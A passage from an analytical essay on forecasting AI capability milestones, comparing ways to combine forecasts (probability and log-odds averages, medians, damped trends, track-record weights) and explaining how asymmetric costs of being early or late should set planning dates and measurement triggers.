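| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of the milestone | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling stops paying, no new method | 18% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Scaling pays, no new method | 42% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Scaling stops paying, new method | 12% | 36% | 4.3 |
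| Scaling pays, new method | 28% | 56% | 15.7 |

The combined forecast is again 23%. The strictest conservative forecast, 1.5%, applies to a case with an 18% chance. Laboratories would probably search harder for new methods if scaling failed, so the two conditions aren't really independent. But if a new method is 54% likely when scaling fails and 34% likely when it succeeds, the combined forecast only falls to 22%.

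A more serious mistake is to use two meanings of "new method". If the 5% excludes even small improvements in algorithms, while the 40% counts only advances as large as reasoning training, no case includes the small improvements and the total is too low. Good conditional estimates are also hard to get. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

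### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Weighting by condition suits forecasts that one person could accept together. It doesn't settle a disagreement in which one forecaster gives the milestone 5% and another gives it 50%, both having already allowed for new methods. The simplest compromise is the average, 27.5%. The main alternative is to average the logits, or log-odds, and convert back:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(0.05) + \operatorname{logit}(0.50)}{2}\right) \approx 0.19.$$

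The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, partly because averaged log-odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Rescaling them to total 100% fixes this, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

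A single overconfident forecaster can also distort an average of log-odds. If nine people give a milestone 50% and a tenth gives it one in a million, the result is 20%. If the tenth says 0%, because their forecast assumes no new methods, the result is 0% whatever the others think. A plain average of the probabilities would be 45% in both cases.

A plain average has the opposite weakness. A commenter on the essay imagines that nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with an example in which ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the sequence's length that the chance is tiny, while the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every common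 strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both examples, so no formula based on them alone can show whether to trust the outlier.

Averaging probabilities is right when exactly one of several models is correct and nobody knows which, so the calculation by condition uses that method. Averaging log-odds often works better for forecasts from people who have each weighed everything they know. A third commenter simulated experts who watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different times. Averaging log-odds did better across a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the better-informed experts. The same commenter says data from Metaculus, a forecasting site, also favour log-odds or the median for single yes-or-no questions.

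Any average of the forecasts is wrong if the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and separate evidence leads each of them to 25%. Each has evidence of three to one against, which combines to nine to one against, so the joint forecast should be 10%, while any average would give 25%. AI forecasters mostly look at the same benchmarks and model releases, so multiplying their evidence this way is rarely justified.

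### The median of many forecasters

The median limits the influence of extreme answers, since a forecast of 0% counts no more than any other forecast below the median. Combining forecasts usually helps, whatever the method. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) cites seven studies in which combining the forecasts of between four and 79 experts cut the error by an average of 12% compared with the typical expert. It recommends combining forecasts from eight to twelve people with different knowledge and likely biases.

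But the median can be unstable when forecasters split into a conservative and an aggressive camp. In this invented group of eleven, one person changes sides.

| Forecasts | Median | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 5%, five say 50% | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Five say 5%, six say 50% | 50% | 30% | 21% |

A median also can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share. The arithmetic is easiest for a plain average. If $n$ forecasters have errors of the same typical size and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average is

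$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

times that of one forecaster. With 100 forecasters and no correlation, the error shrinks to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.5 it shrinks only to 71%, and adding another thousand people would hardly help. This is probably what happened to the LEAP panel on time horizons, where experts, superforecasters and the public all expected too little growth.

The spread of forecasts can be more informative than the median. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, AI almost immediately reached the score that the median expert had forecast for 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. Readers who looked only at the median would have missed these higher forecasts, which were closest to what was happening.

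### The damped trend

For quantities such as scores or revenue, one formula covers both the no-change forecast and the trend forecast, as well as everything between them. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, take the latest level $S$ and the growth per period $T$, and shrink the growth by a factor $\phi$ each period. The forecast for $m$ periods ahead is

$$S + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^m)\,T.$$

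If $\phi$ is 0, this is the no-change forecast. If it is 1, growth continues in a straight line. In between, the forecast rises more and more slowly towards $S + \phi T/(1-\phi)$. On the invented benchmark, where the best score is 40% and has been rising by 12 points a year, a $\phi$ of 0.8 gives

$$40 + 12 \times (0.8 + 0.64) \approx 57\%$$

in two years, compared with 40% for no change and 64% for the trend. The score would eventually level off at 88%.

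In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) interprets $\phi/(1-\phi)$ as the average number of periods before a trend changes. Trends last about one period when $\phi$ is 0.5, so extending them is foolish, and about nine periods when $\phi$ is 0.9. He recommends letting the data determine $\phi$. When he and McKenzie did this for 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, the fitted model damped the trend in 84% of them.

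On 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, Gardner and McKenzie found an average error of 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a straight-line trend, and damping's advantage was larger for more distant forecasts. Gardner also cites a review of thirty years of published forecasts about new technologies and markets, which found that most were too high and that the largest errors came from forecasts that growth would accelerate.

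### The "Golden Rule" of forecasting

Armstrong and colleagues make the broadest case for caution. Their Golden Rule is "be conservative", meaning that a forecast should agree with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derive 28 guidelines from this rule, including damping unstable trends, combining forecasts and using the longest relevant series of data. They found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, of which 102 supported the guidelines. Following a single guideline reduced error by 31% on average, so breaking one raises error by about 44%, the figure in their reply to critics, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015).

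The amount of evidence behind these averages varies widely. Eight papers on damping unstable trends found an average reduction of 12%, while several of the largest reductions come from one paper each. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the main ideas but object to applying them without looking at the data. Another commentary, *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), raises the importance of highly improbable events. A damped trend doesn't account for such events, so a forecaster who uses one still has to add the chance of a new method separately.

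Damping is least suitable for quantities that grow by a constant factor. Suppose something has doubled every year and is now 8. Five methods give very different forecasts for three years from now.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 |
| Damped straight line, $\phi$ = 0.8 | 16 |
| Straight line | 20 |
| Damped growth on a logarithmic scale, $\phi$ = 0.8 | 31 |
| Continued doubling | 64 |

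Damping a straight-line forecast adds a second conservative assumption, because the straight line already assumes that growth will fall from 100% a year to 50% and then lower. Damping would have made forecasts of METR's time horizon worse this year even on a logarithmic scale. METR's middle growth rate gives a forecast of 35 hours for January 2027, and damping with an annual $\phi$ of 0.8 lowers it to 23 hours, but models could reportedly finish 40-hour tasks by November.

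The problem appeared in the original tests too. Gardner and McKenzie compared their method with a commercial system that damped every series, and found that the system's long-range forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong. In a smaller sample, most of the yearly series had strong trends, so their own method damped only about a fifth of them.

Armstrong and colleagues make exceptions for the same reason. They began with the idea that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, but dropped it because a large change sometimes fits better with what is known. For example, they would not call it conservative to predict that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer performance, will weaken without strong evidence that its causes have changed. They also advise against damping when people expect a "substantially improved product". The Golden Rule therefore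 gives little support to a forecast that AI will stand still because the future is uncertain, even if that forecast is also called "conservative".

Their advice to separate causes is more useful here. To forecast road deaths, for instance, they would forecast the miles people drive and the deaths per mile separately, and then multiply. On the invented benchmark, 5 of the 12 yearly points came from scaling and 7 from new methods. A forecaster who expects only the gains from scaling to fade could apply a $\phi$ of 0.5 to the 5 points and leave the 7 alone. The forecast for two years ahead is then

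$$40 + 5 \times (0.5 + 0.25) + 14 \approx 58\%.$$

This is close to the 57% from damping everything, but anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to change.

### Weighting by track record

Another way to combine forecasts is to give more weight to forecasters who have done better. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's starting weight by the probabilities they gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes: the scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and gold at the IMO. If the four questions were independent, the ratio between the two groups would be

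$$\frac{0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086}{0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023} \approx 65.$$

Groups that started with equal weights would end up with 98.5% for the experts and 1.5% for the superforecasters.

The questions were not independent, because progress in language models drove all four results. A superforecaster who learned that MATH scores had risen sharply would also have raised their forecasts for MMLU and the IMO. Each group would therefore have given all four outcomes together a much higher probability than the product of its four forecasts, but nobody asked for that probability. In the extreme case, each group had a single belief about whether AI would progress quickly, and all four questions measured that belief. The ratio should then be about the same as on a typical single question, which is $65^{1/4}$, or 2.8.

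For the cases in between, a rule of thumb is that four results with an average correlation of $\rho$ carry about as much information as $4/(1+3\rho)$ independent ones, so the ratio shrinks to $65^{1/(1+3\rho)}$. The last column below shows the result of applying the weights to the tournament's open question about Nick Bostrom and artificial general intelligence, for which the experts forecast 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

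| Correlation | Ratio | Experts' weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 98% | 8.9% |
| 0.25 | 11 | 92% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 84% | 7.7% |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 78% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 74% | 6.9% |

A ratio between 3 and 5 seems reasonable. The three test scores rose largely because of the same models, and MATH and the IMO both consist of competition mathematics. But the IMO result came later and owed much to reasoning training, so it is partly separate evidence. The choice of ratio makes little difference, since the combined forecast stays between 6.9% and 8.9%. The bigger problem is that no set of weights can produce a forecast above 9%, although both groups' forecasts had been too low on all four AI questions.

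The experts may also have done better because they were more optimistic about technology in general, which made them less accurate than the superforecasters on green hydrogen and carbon capture. Forecasters who are given more weight for their accuracy on AI benchmarks shouldn't automatically be given more weight on other subjects, or even on other questions about AI.

Two results count against relying heavily on track records. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the whole tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Short-run accuracy also didn't correlate with beliefs about long-term risks.

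In the AI Digest survey of 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected them later averaged +0.059. According to Epoch AI, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference may be small partly because some people with long timelines expect AI benchmark scores to rise quickly but think high scores mean little for real work.

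Correcting a forecaster's usual bias can be more useful than changing the weight given to their forecasts. Todd notes that anyone who took AI company leaders' predictions for six months ahead and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The pace ratio allows the same correction. If a source's past forecasts had a ratio of 0.75, its forecast of two years becomes 2/0.75, or about two years and eight months. This works only while the bias lasts, and forecasters who read their own grades may already have corrected for it.

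### Splitting the difference between two trends

When a trend speeds up, forecasts that use a rate halfway between the old rate and the new one can be too low, as Todd's were in early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the old rate was 8.3 points a year and the new one is 15.5, so the halfway rate is 11.9. Starting from 154 in November 2025, the old rate gives 161 for September 2026, the halfway rate gives 164 and the new rate gives 167. The actual score was 166.

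A forecast halfway between the two trends is sometimes reasonable. If the trends are equally likely, the midpoint has the lowest expected squared error. Armstrong and colleagues recommend pulling a short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two point in opposite directions and no major cause has changed. Neither condition held for AI, where both trends pointed upwards and reasoning training was a major new cause. Gardner knows of no evidence for this guideline even where it does apply, and points out that any lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure from the old trend.

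With exponential growth, the midpoint between two forecasts depends on how you calculate it. METR's slowest growth rate gives a time horizon of 18 hours in January 2027, and its fastest gives 87. The arithmetic midpoint is 53 hours, the logarithmic midpoint is 40, and averaging the two doubling times gives 30. The error from using a midpoint also grows with time. By January 2029, the slow trend gives about 240 hours and the fast one about 25,000, so the logarithmic midpoint, about 2,500 hours, is wrong by a factor of ten whichever trend continues.

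The worst mistake is to treat the midpoint as the most likely outcome and put a narrow range around it. This makes a forecaster almost certain that the horizon will pass 1,000 hours within three years, when giving each trend a 50% chance implies a probability of about one half. Keeping the two trends separate also lets the forecaster learn which is right. If a trend's forecast of the index typically misses by three points, with normally distributed errors, the score of 166 in September raises the chance of the fast trend from 50% to 80%. If the typical miss is two points, the chance rises to 96%. In either case, the forecast should then move from the midpoint towards the fast trend.

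Two trends may not be enough, either. Todd says he also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

### A checklist for revising the weights

1. Write down the current weights, and the probability each forecast gives to the next result, before that result arrives.
2. When it arrives, multiply each weight by that probability and rescale. If a conservative and an aggressive forecast start with equal weights and gave the result 10% and 40%, the new weights are 20% and 80%.
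3. Count several scores from one new model as little more than one result. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the 2025 survey was about 30% below the final score before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards, so forecasters can also overreact to a single release.
4. Lower the chance of a new method as time passes without one. After one quiet year, the 40% chance over three years becomes $1 - (17/19)^3$, or 28%, over the remaining two, and the combined forecast for the milestone falls from 23% to at most 18%.
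5. If a new method arrives, drop the forecast that assumed none and use the one that assumed it, after checking how much the method helps with the task in question.
6. If every forecast gave the result a low probability, add a new forecast. Changing the weights can't fix an error that all of them share.
7. Keep separate weights for benchmark scores, revenue and effects on employment, because the same forecasters have done well on one and badly on another.
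8. Decide in advance which events should prompt a full review. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

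## Deciding what to plan for when errors cost different amounts

A combined forecast gives the chance that an ability will have arrived by each date, but a government or firm still has to choose when to be ready. Whether it is careful to choose a later date depends on how much harm would come from being ready too late compared with too early. Many people would choose the middle of the forecast, or a later date if they wanted to be "conservative".

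### Two meanings of "conservative"

Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, distinguishes conservative predictions, which assume little change, from conservative decisions, which leave a margin of safety. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge. Planners making a conservative estimate of revenue assume that half the expected number of people will drive across, while engineers making a conservative design assume ten times the expected number, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. If the engineers used the revenue assumption, the bridge might fall down.

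One of Bensinger's readers suggested a definition that covers both: taking proper account of the worst case. The investor's worst case is an empty bridge, and the engineer's is an overloaded one. Likewise, planning around a forecast that AI will hardly change is cautious only if the worst outcome is preparing for an ability that never comes.

Another reader objected that preparing for the most extreme AI scenarios is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. Bensinger replied that he wanted people who put a danger at one in ten to act on that estimate, and that he wasn't asking anyone to prepare for one-in-a-thousand risks. In a 2022 survey he cites, 48% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Only 17% of those invited responded, however, and worried researchers may have been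 more likely to respond. The objection is fair to the extent that a worst case alone can justify any amount of preparation, so a planner also needs to consider its probability.

### The planning rule

Suppose that each year of being ready too late costs $C_{\text{late}}$ and each year of being ready too early costs $C_{\text{early}}$. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that the ability has arrived by date $x$. Now consider putting off readiness by one more day. If the ability is already here, which has probability $F(x)$, the delay adds a day of the late cost. If it isn't, the delay saves a day of the early cost. Waiting is worthwhile until the two balance:

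$$C_{\text{late}}\,F(x) = C_{\text{early}}\,(1-F(x)), \quad\text{so}\quad F(x) = \frac{C_{\text{early}}}{C_{\text{early}}+C_{\text{late}}}.$$

If being a year late costs four times as much as being a year early, the right-hand side is 1/5, and the planner should be ready by the date with a 20% chance that the ability has arrived. If the costs are reversed, the planner should use the date with an 80% chance. The median is the best choice only when the costs are equal. Gneiting gives the same result for forecasts scored by a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, and traces it to textbooks of the 1960s.

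This invented example has nine equally likely arrival dates: the start of 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2055. The cumulative chance of arrival passes 20% in 2029, 50% in 2033 and 80% in 2045. The last two columns give the average loss from each plan, counting each year of the less serious error as 1.

| Ready by | Average years late | Average years early | Cost if late years count four times | Cost if early years count four times |
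|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 29.9 |
| 2033 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| 2045 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 40.2 | 14.2 |

In either case, planning for the median costs 40% to 50% more than the best plan. Planning for the wrong end costs about twice as much in one case and five times as much in the other.

The median hardly matters to a planner who mainly fears being late. If a new argument persuades the forecaster to make the last five dates ten years later, the median moves from 2033 to 2043, but this planner should still be ready by 2029. The decision depends on how likely the ability is in the next few years, and an assumption of no new methods distorts that probability most. If being late is four times as bad as being early, the combined 23% chance of the invented milestone justifies being ready within three years, but the 5% chance under present methods doesn't.

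The cost ratio is usually a guess. A rough guess is enough when being late is the worse error, because a ratio of three to one gives 2030 and nine to one gives 2028. The guess matters more when being early is the worse error, because the same ratios give 2040 and 2055. If there is more than a 20% chance that the ability never arrives, there is no date by which it is 80% likely to have arrived, and a planner in that position shouldn't commit to a date.

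### Defending against attacks and reorganising work

An attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences.

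If a government strengthens those defences a year late, they stay exposed for that year, whereas acting a year early mostly means spending the money sooner than necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to look for weaknesses in these systems, paying people who report flaws in them, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI. Nobody has measured how much worse one error is than the other, but being late looks worse, which points to planning for the 20% date or earlier.

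The same government might decide the opposite about restricting which models companies can release. An early restriction takes useful tools away from everyone and burdens companies that have harmed nobody, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated. They point out that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software but later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also think limits on AI models would gain a few months at most. If so, the same forecast can support building defences by 2029 and holding off on restrictions for much longer. Someone who thinks those months could prevent an irreversible disaster would use a different ratio and get a different date.

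A firm that closes its bookkeeping department too early, or a school that stops teaching programming too early, loses staff and knowledge that take years to rebuild. If it waits too long, it pays for some unnecessary work but can copy whoever went first. This favors planning for the 80% date. But a software company whose rivals become twice as fast may not survive being late.

Attackers and firms also need different levels of reliability. If an attacker's AI succeeds half the time, five independent attempts give it a 97% chance of getting in at least once. If a firm's AI gets each of 20 bookkeeping steps right 95% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 36% of the time. So a system could be good enough for the attacker long before the firm can depend on it.

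Forecasters who otherwise disagree accept that reliability may lag. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people behind AI 2027 agree that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, but that forecast already looks doubtful after AI's work in mathematics in 2026. They may also be too cautious about everyday errands, but a firm that reorganises now is betting that AI will handle them reliably by the end of 2029.

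### Plans that wait for a measurement

A firm can put off deciding whether to reorganise in 2045 by planning in stages. It takes the cheap steps first and makes each expensive step depend on a measured result. For example, it could have AI do the accounts alongside its bookkeepers for six months. If the AI makes serious errors no more often than they do, the firm stops replacing bookkeepers who leave. It reorganises the department only after another full year of good results.

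A government that fears being late needs a trigger that leaves enough time to act. Suppose that an attack becomes practical at a time horizon of $H$, the defences take $w$ months to build, results come out $d$ months late, and the horizon doubles every $D$ months. The government should then start when the published horizon reaches

$$H \times 2^{-(w+d)/D}.$$

Suppose $H$ is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the defences take a year, and results are four months late. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, there are four doublings in the 16 months, so the trigger is 10 hours. METR published a 12-hour result in February 2026, so on these invented numbers the government should already have started on the defences.

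ErnestScribbler estimates the systematic error in the measured horizon at a factor of 2.3. To allow for it, a government that wants to be safe would lower its trigger from 10 hours to about 4. A firm that fears moving too early would multiply by the same factor, waiting for a measured horizon of about 370 hours before it assumes an ability that needs 160. Doublings also don't always give equal warning. Fithian finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a trigger in that range would have given much less notice than the formula suggests.

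A good trigger is a measurement of something close to the ability that matters, made by someone with no stake in the result. As with a forecast, the planner chooses the test and its version beforehand, but also writes down who will act and what they will do. Otherwise people can argue about the evidence indefinitely. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's warning from 2017 that there is no fire alarm for human-level AI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", and everyone waits for someone else to react first. A written trigger reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. METR's interval for that 12-hour result was very wide, so the planner should also specify which part of the interval counts. The government could act once the upper end reaches the chosen level, and the firm could wait until the lower end does.

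Triggers based on test scores stop working when scores bunch near the top. According to the Asterisk essay, AI might match or beat the best people by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A plan whose later stages depend on those tests would then have no triggers left. A flawed test can also make a trigger unreachable. If OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is right, a system would need leaked answers to reach 90% on that test. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure".

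Open-ended tests may stay useful longer because they are harder to saturate. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of larger effects. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. However, expert review takes time, and reviewers can disagree.

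Results can also come too late. A company may use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it. It may also redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's study. Both sides in the Asterisk essay want companies to publish capability trends and safety incidents quickly, and say that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. A staged plan therefore needs a rule for missing data. If no usable result has appeared by the 20% date, a government that fears acting too late should act anyway, while a firm that fears acting too early should keep waiting.

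### Who carries the burden of proof

Astral Codex Ten puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI progress will stop before AI becomes dangerous. Sceptics can answer that a world transformed by AI would be unprecedented, so the people predicting it should have to prove it.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), took the sceptics' argument seriously. He suggested that when a claim sounds too wild, a simple comparison usually makes it look unlikely. Someone who expects their start-up to become the next Google, for instance, should consider how many start-ups there are. He looked for similar comparisons for AI that could automate scientific progress. One estimate, based on little more than how long and how hard people had tried to build general AI, gave an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures were more than 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100.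 Two centuries of steady economic growth made him especially doubtful about dates before 2036, but he concluded that the burden of proof on careful forecasts wasn't enormous. He disclosed that three of the four lines of research he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, the funder he helped to run.

How much proof a planner needs depends on the cost of each kind of error. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Under the planning rule, even the 8% estimate would justify being ready by 2036 if being late cost at least 11.5 times as much as being early. A firm for which being early cost four times as much as being late would need a probability of at least 80%. The burden of proof therefore doesn't fall on the same side in every decision, and anyone who demands proof before acting is assuming, perhaps without realizing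 it, that being early would cost much more than being late.

Kapoor and colleagues accept part of each side's case. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the slower pace as a reason to relax, and want to know how institutions could test drugs faster. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

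Resilience is attractive because a government can invest in it without first deciding which forecast is right. The Asterisk essay adds measures that both camps support, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

But slow institutions have to build the defences too. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. If strengthening hospitals and power grids takes five years, a government that wants to be ready by 2029 should have begun in 2024. Their argument that institutions move slowly is therefore a reason to start early, especially since attackers don't have to wait for those institutions.

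The shared measures may also not be enough if AI comes to match the best people at nearly everything. The AI 2027 forecasters expect other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider solving alignment (making AI behave as people intend) extremely important. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but put more weight on other safeguards. A government dividing its money between alignment and other safeguards still needs to estimate how likely such AI is and how soon it could arrive.
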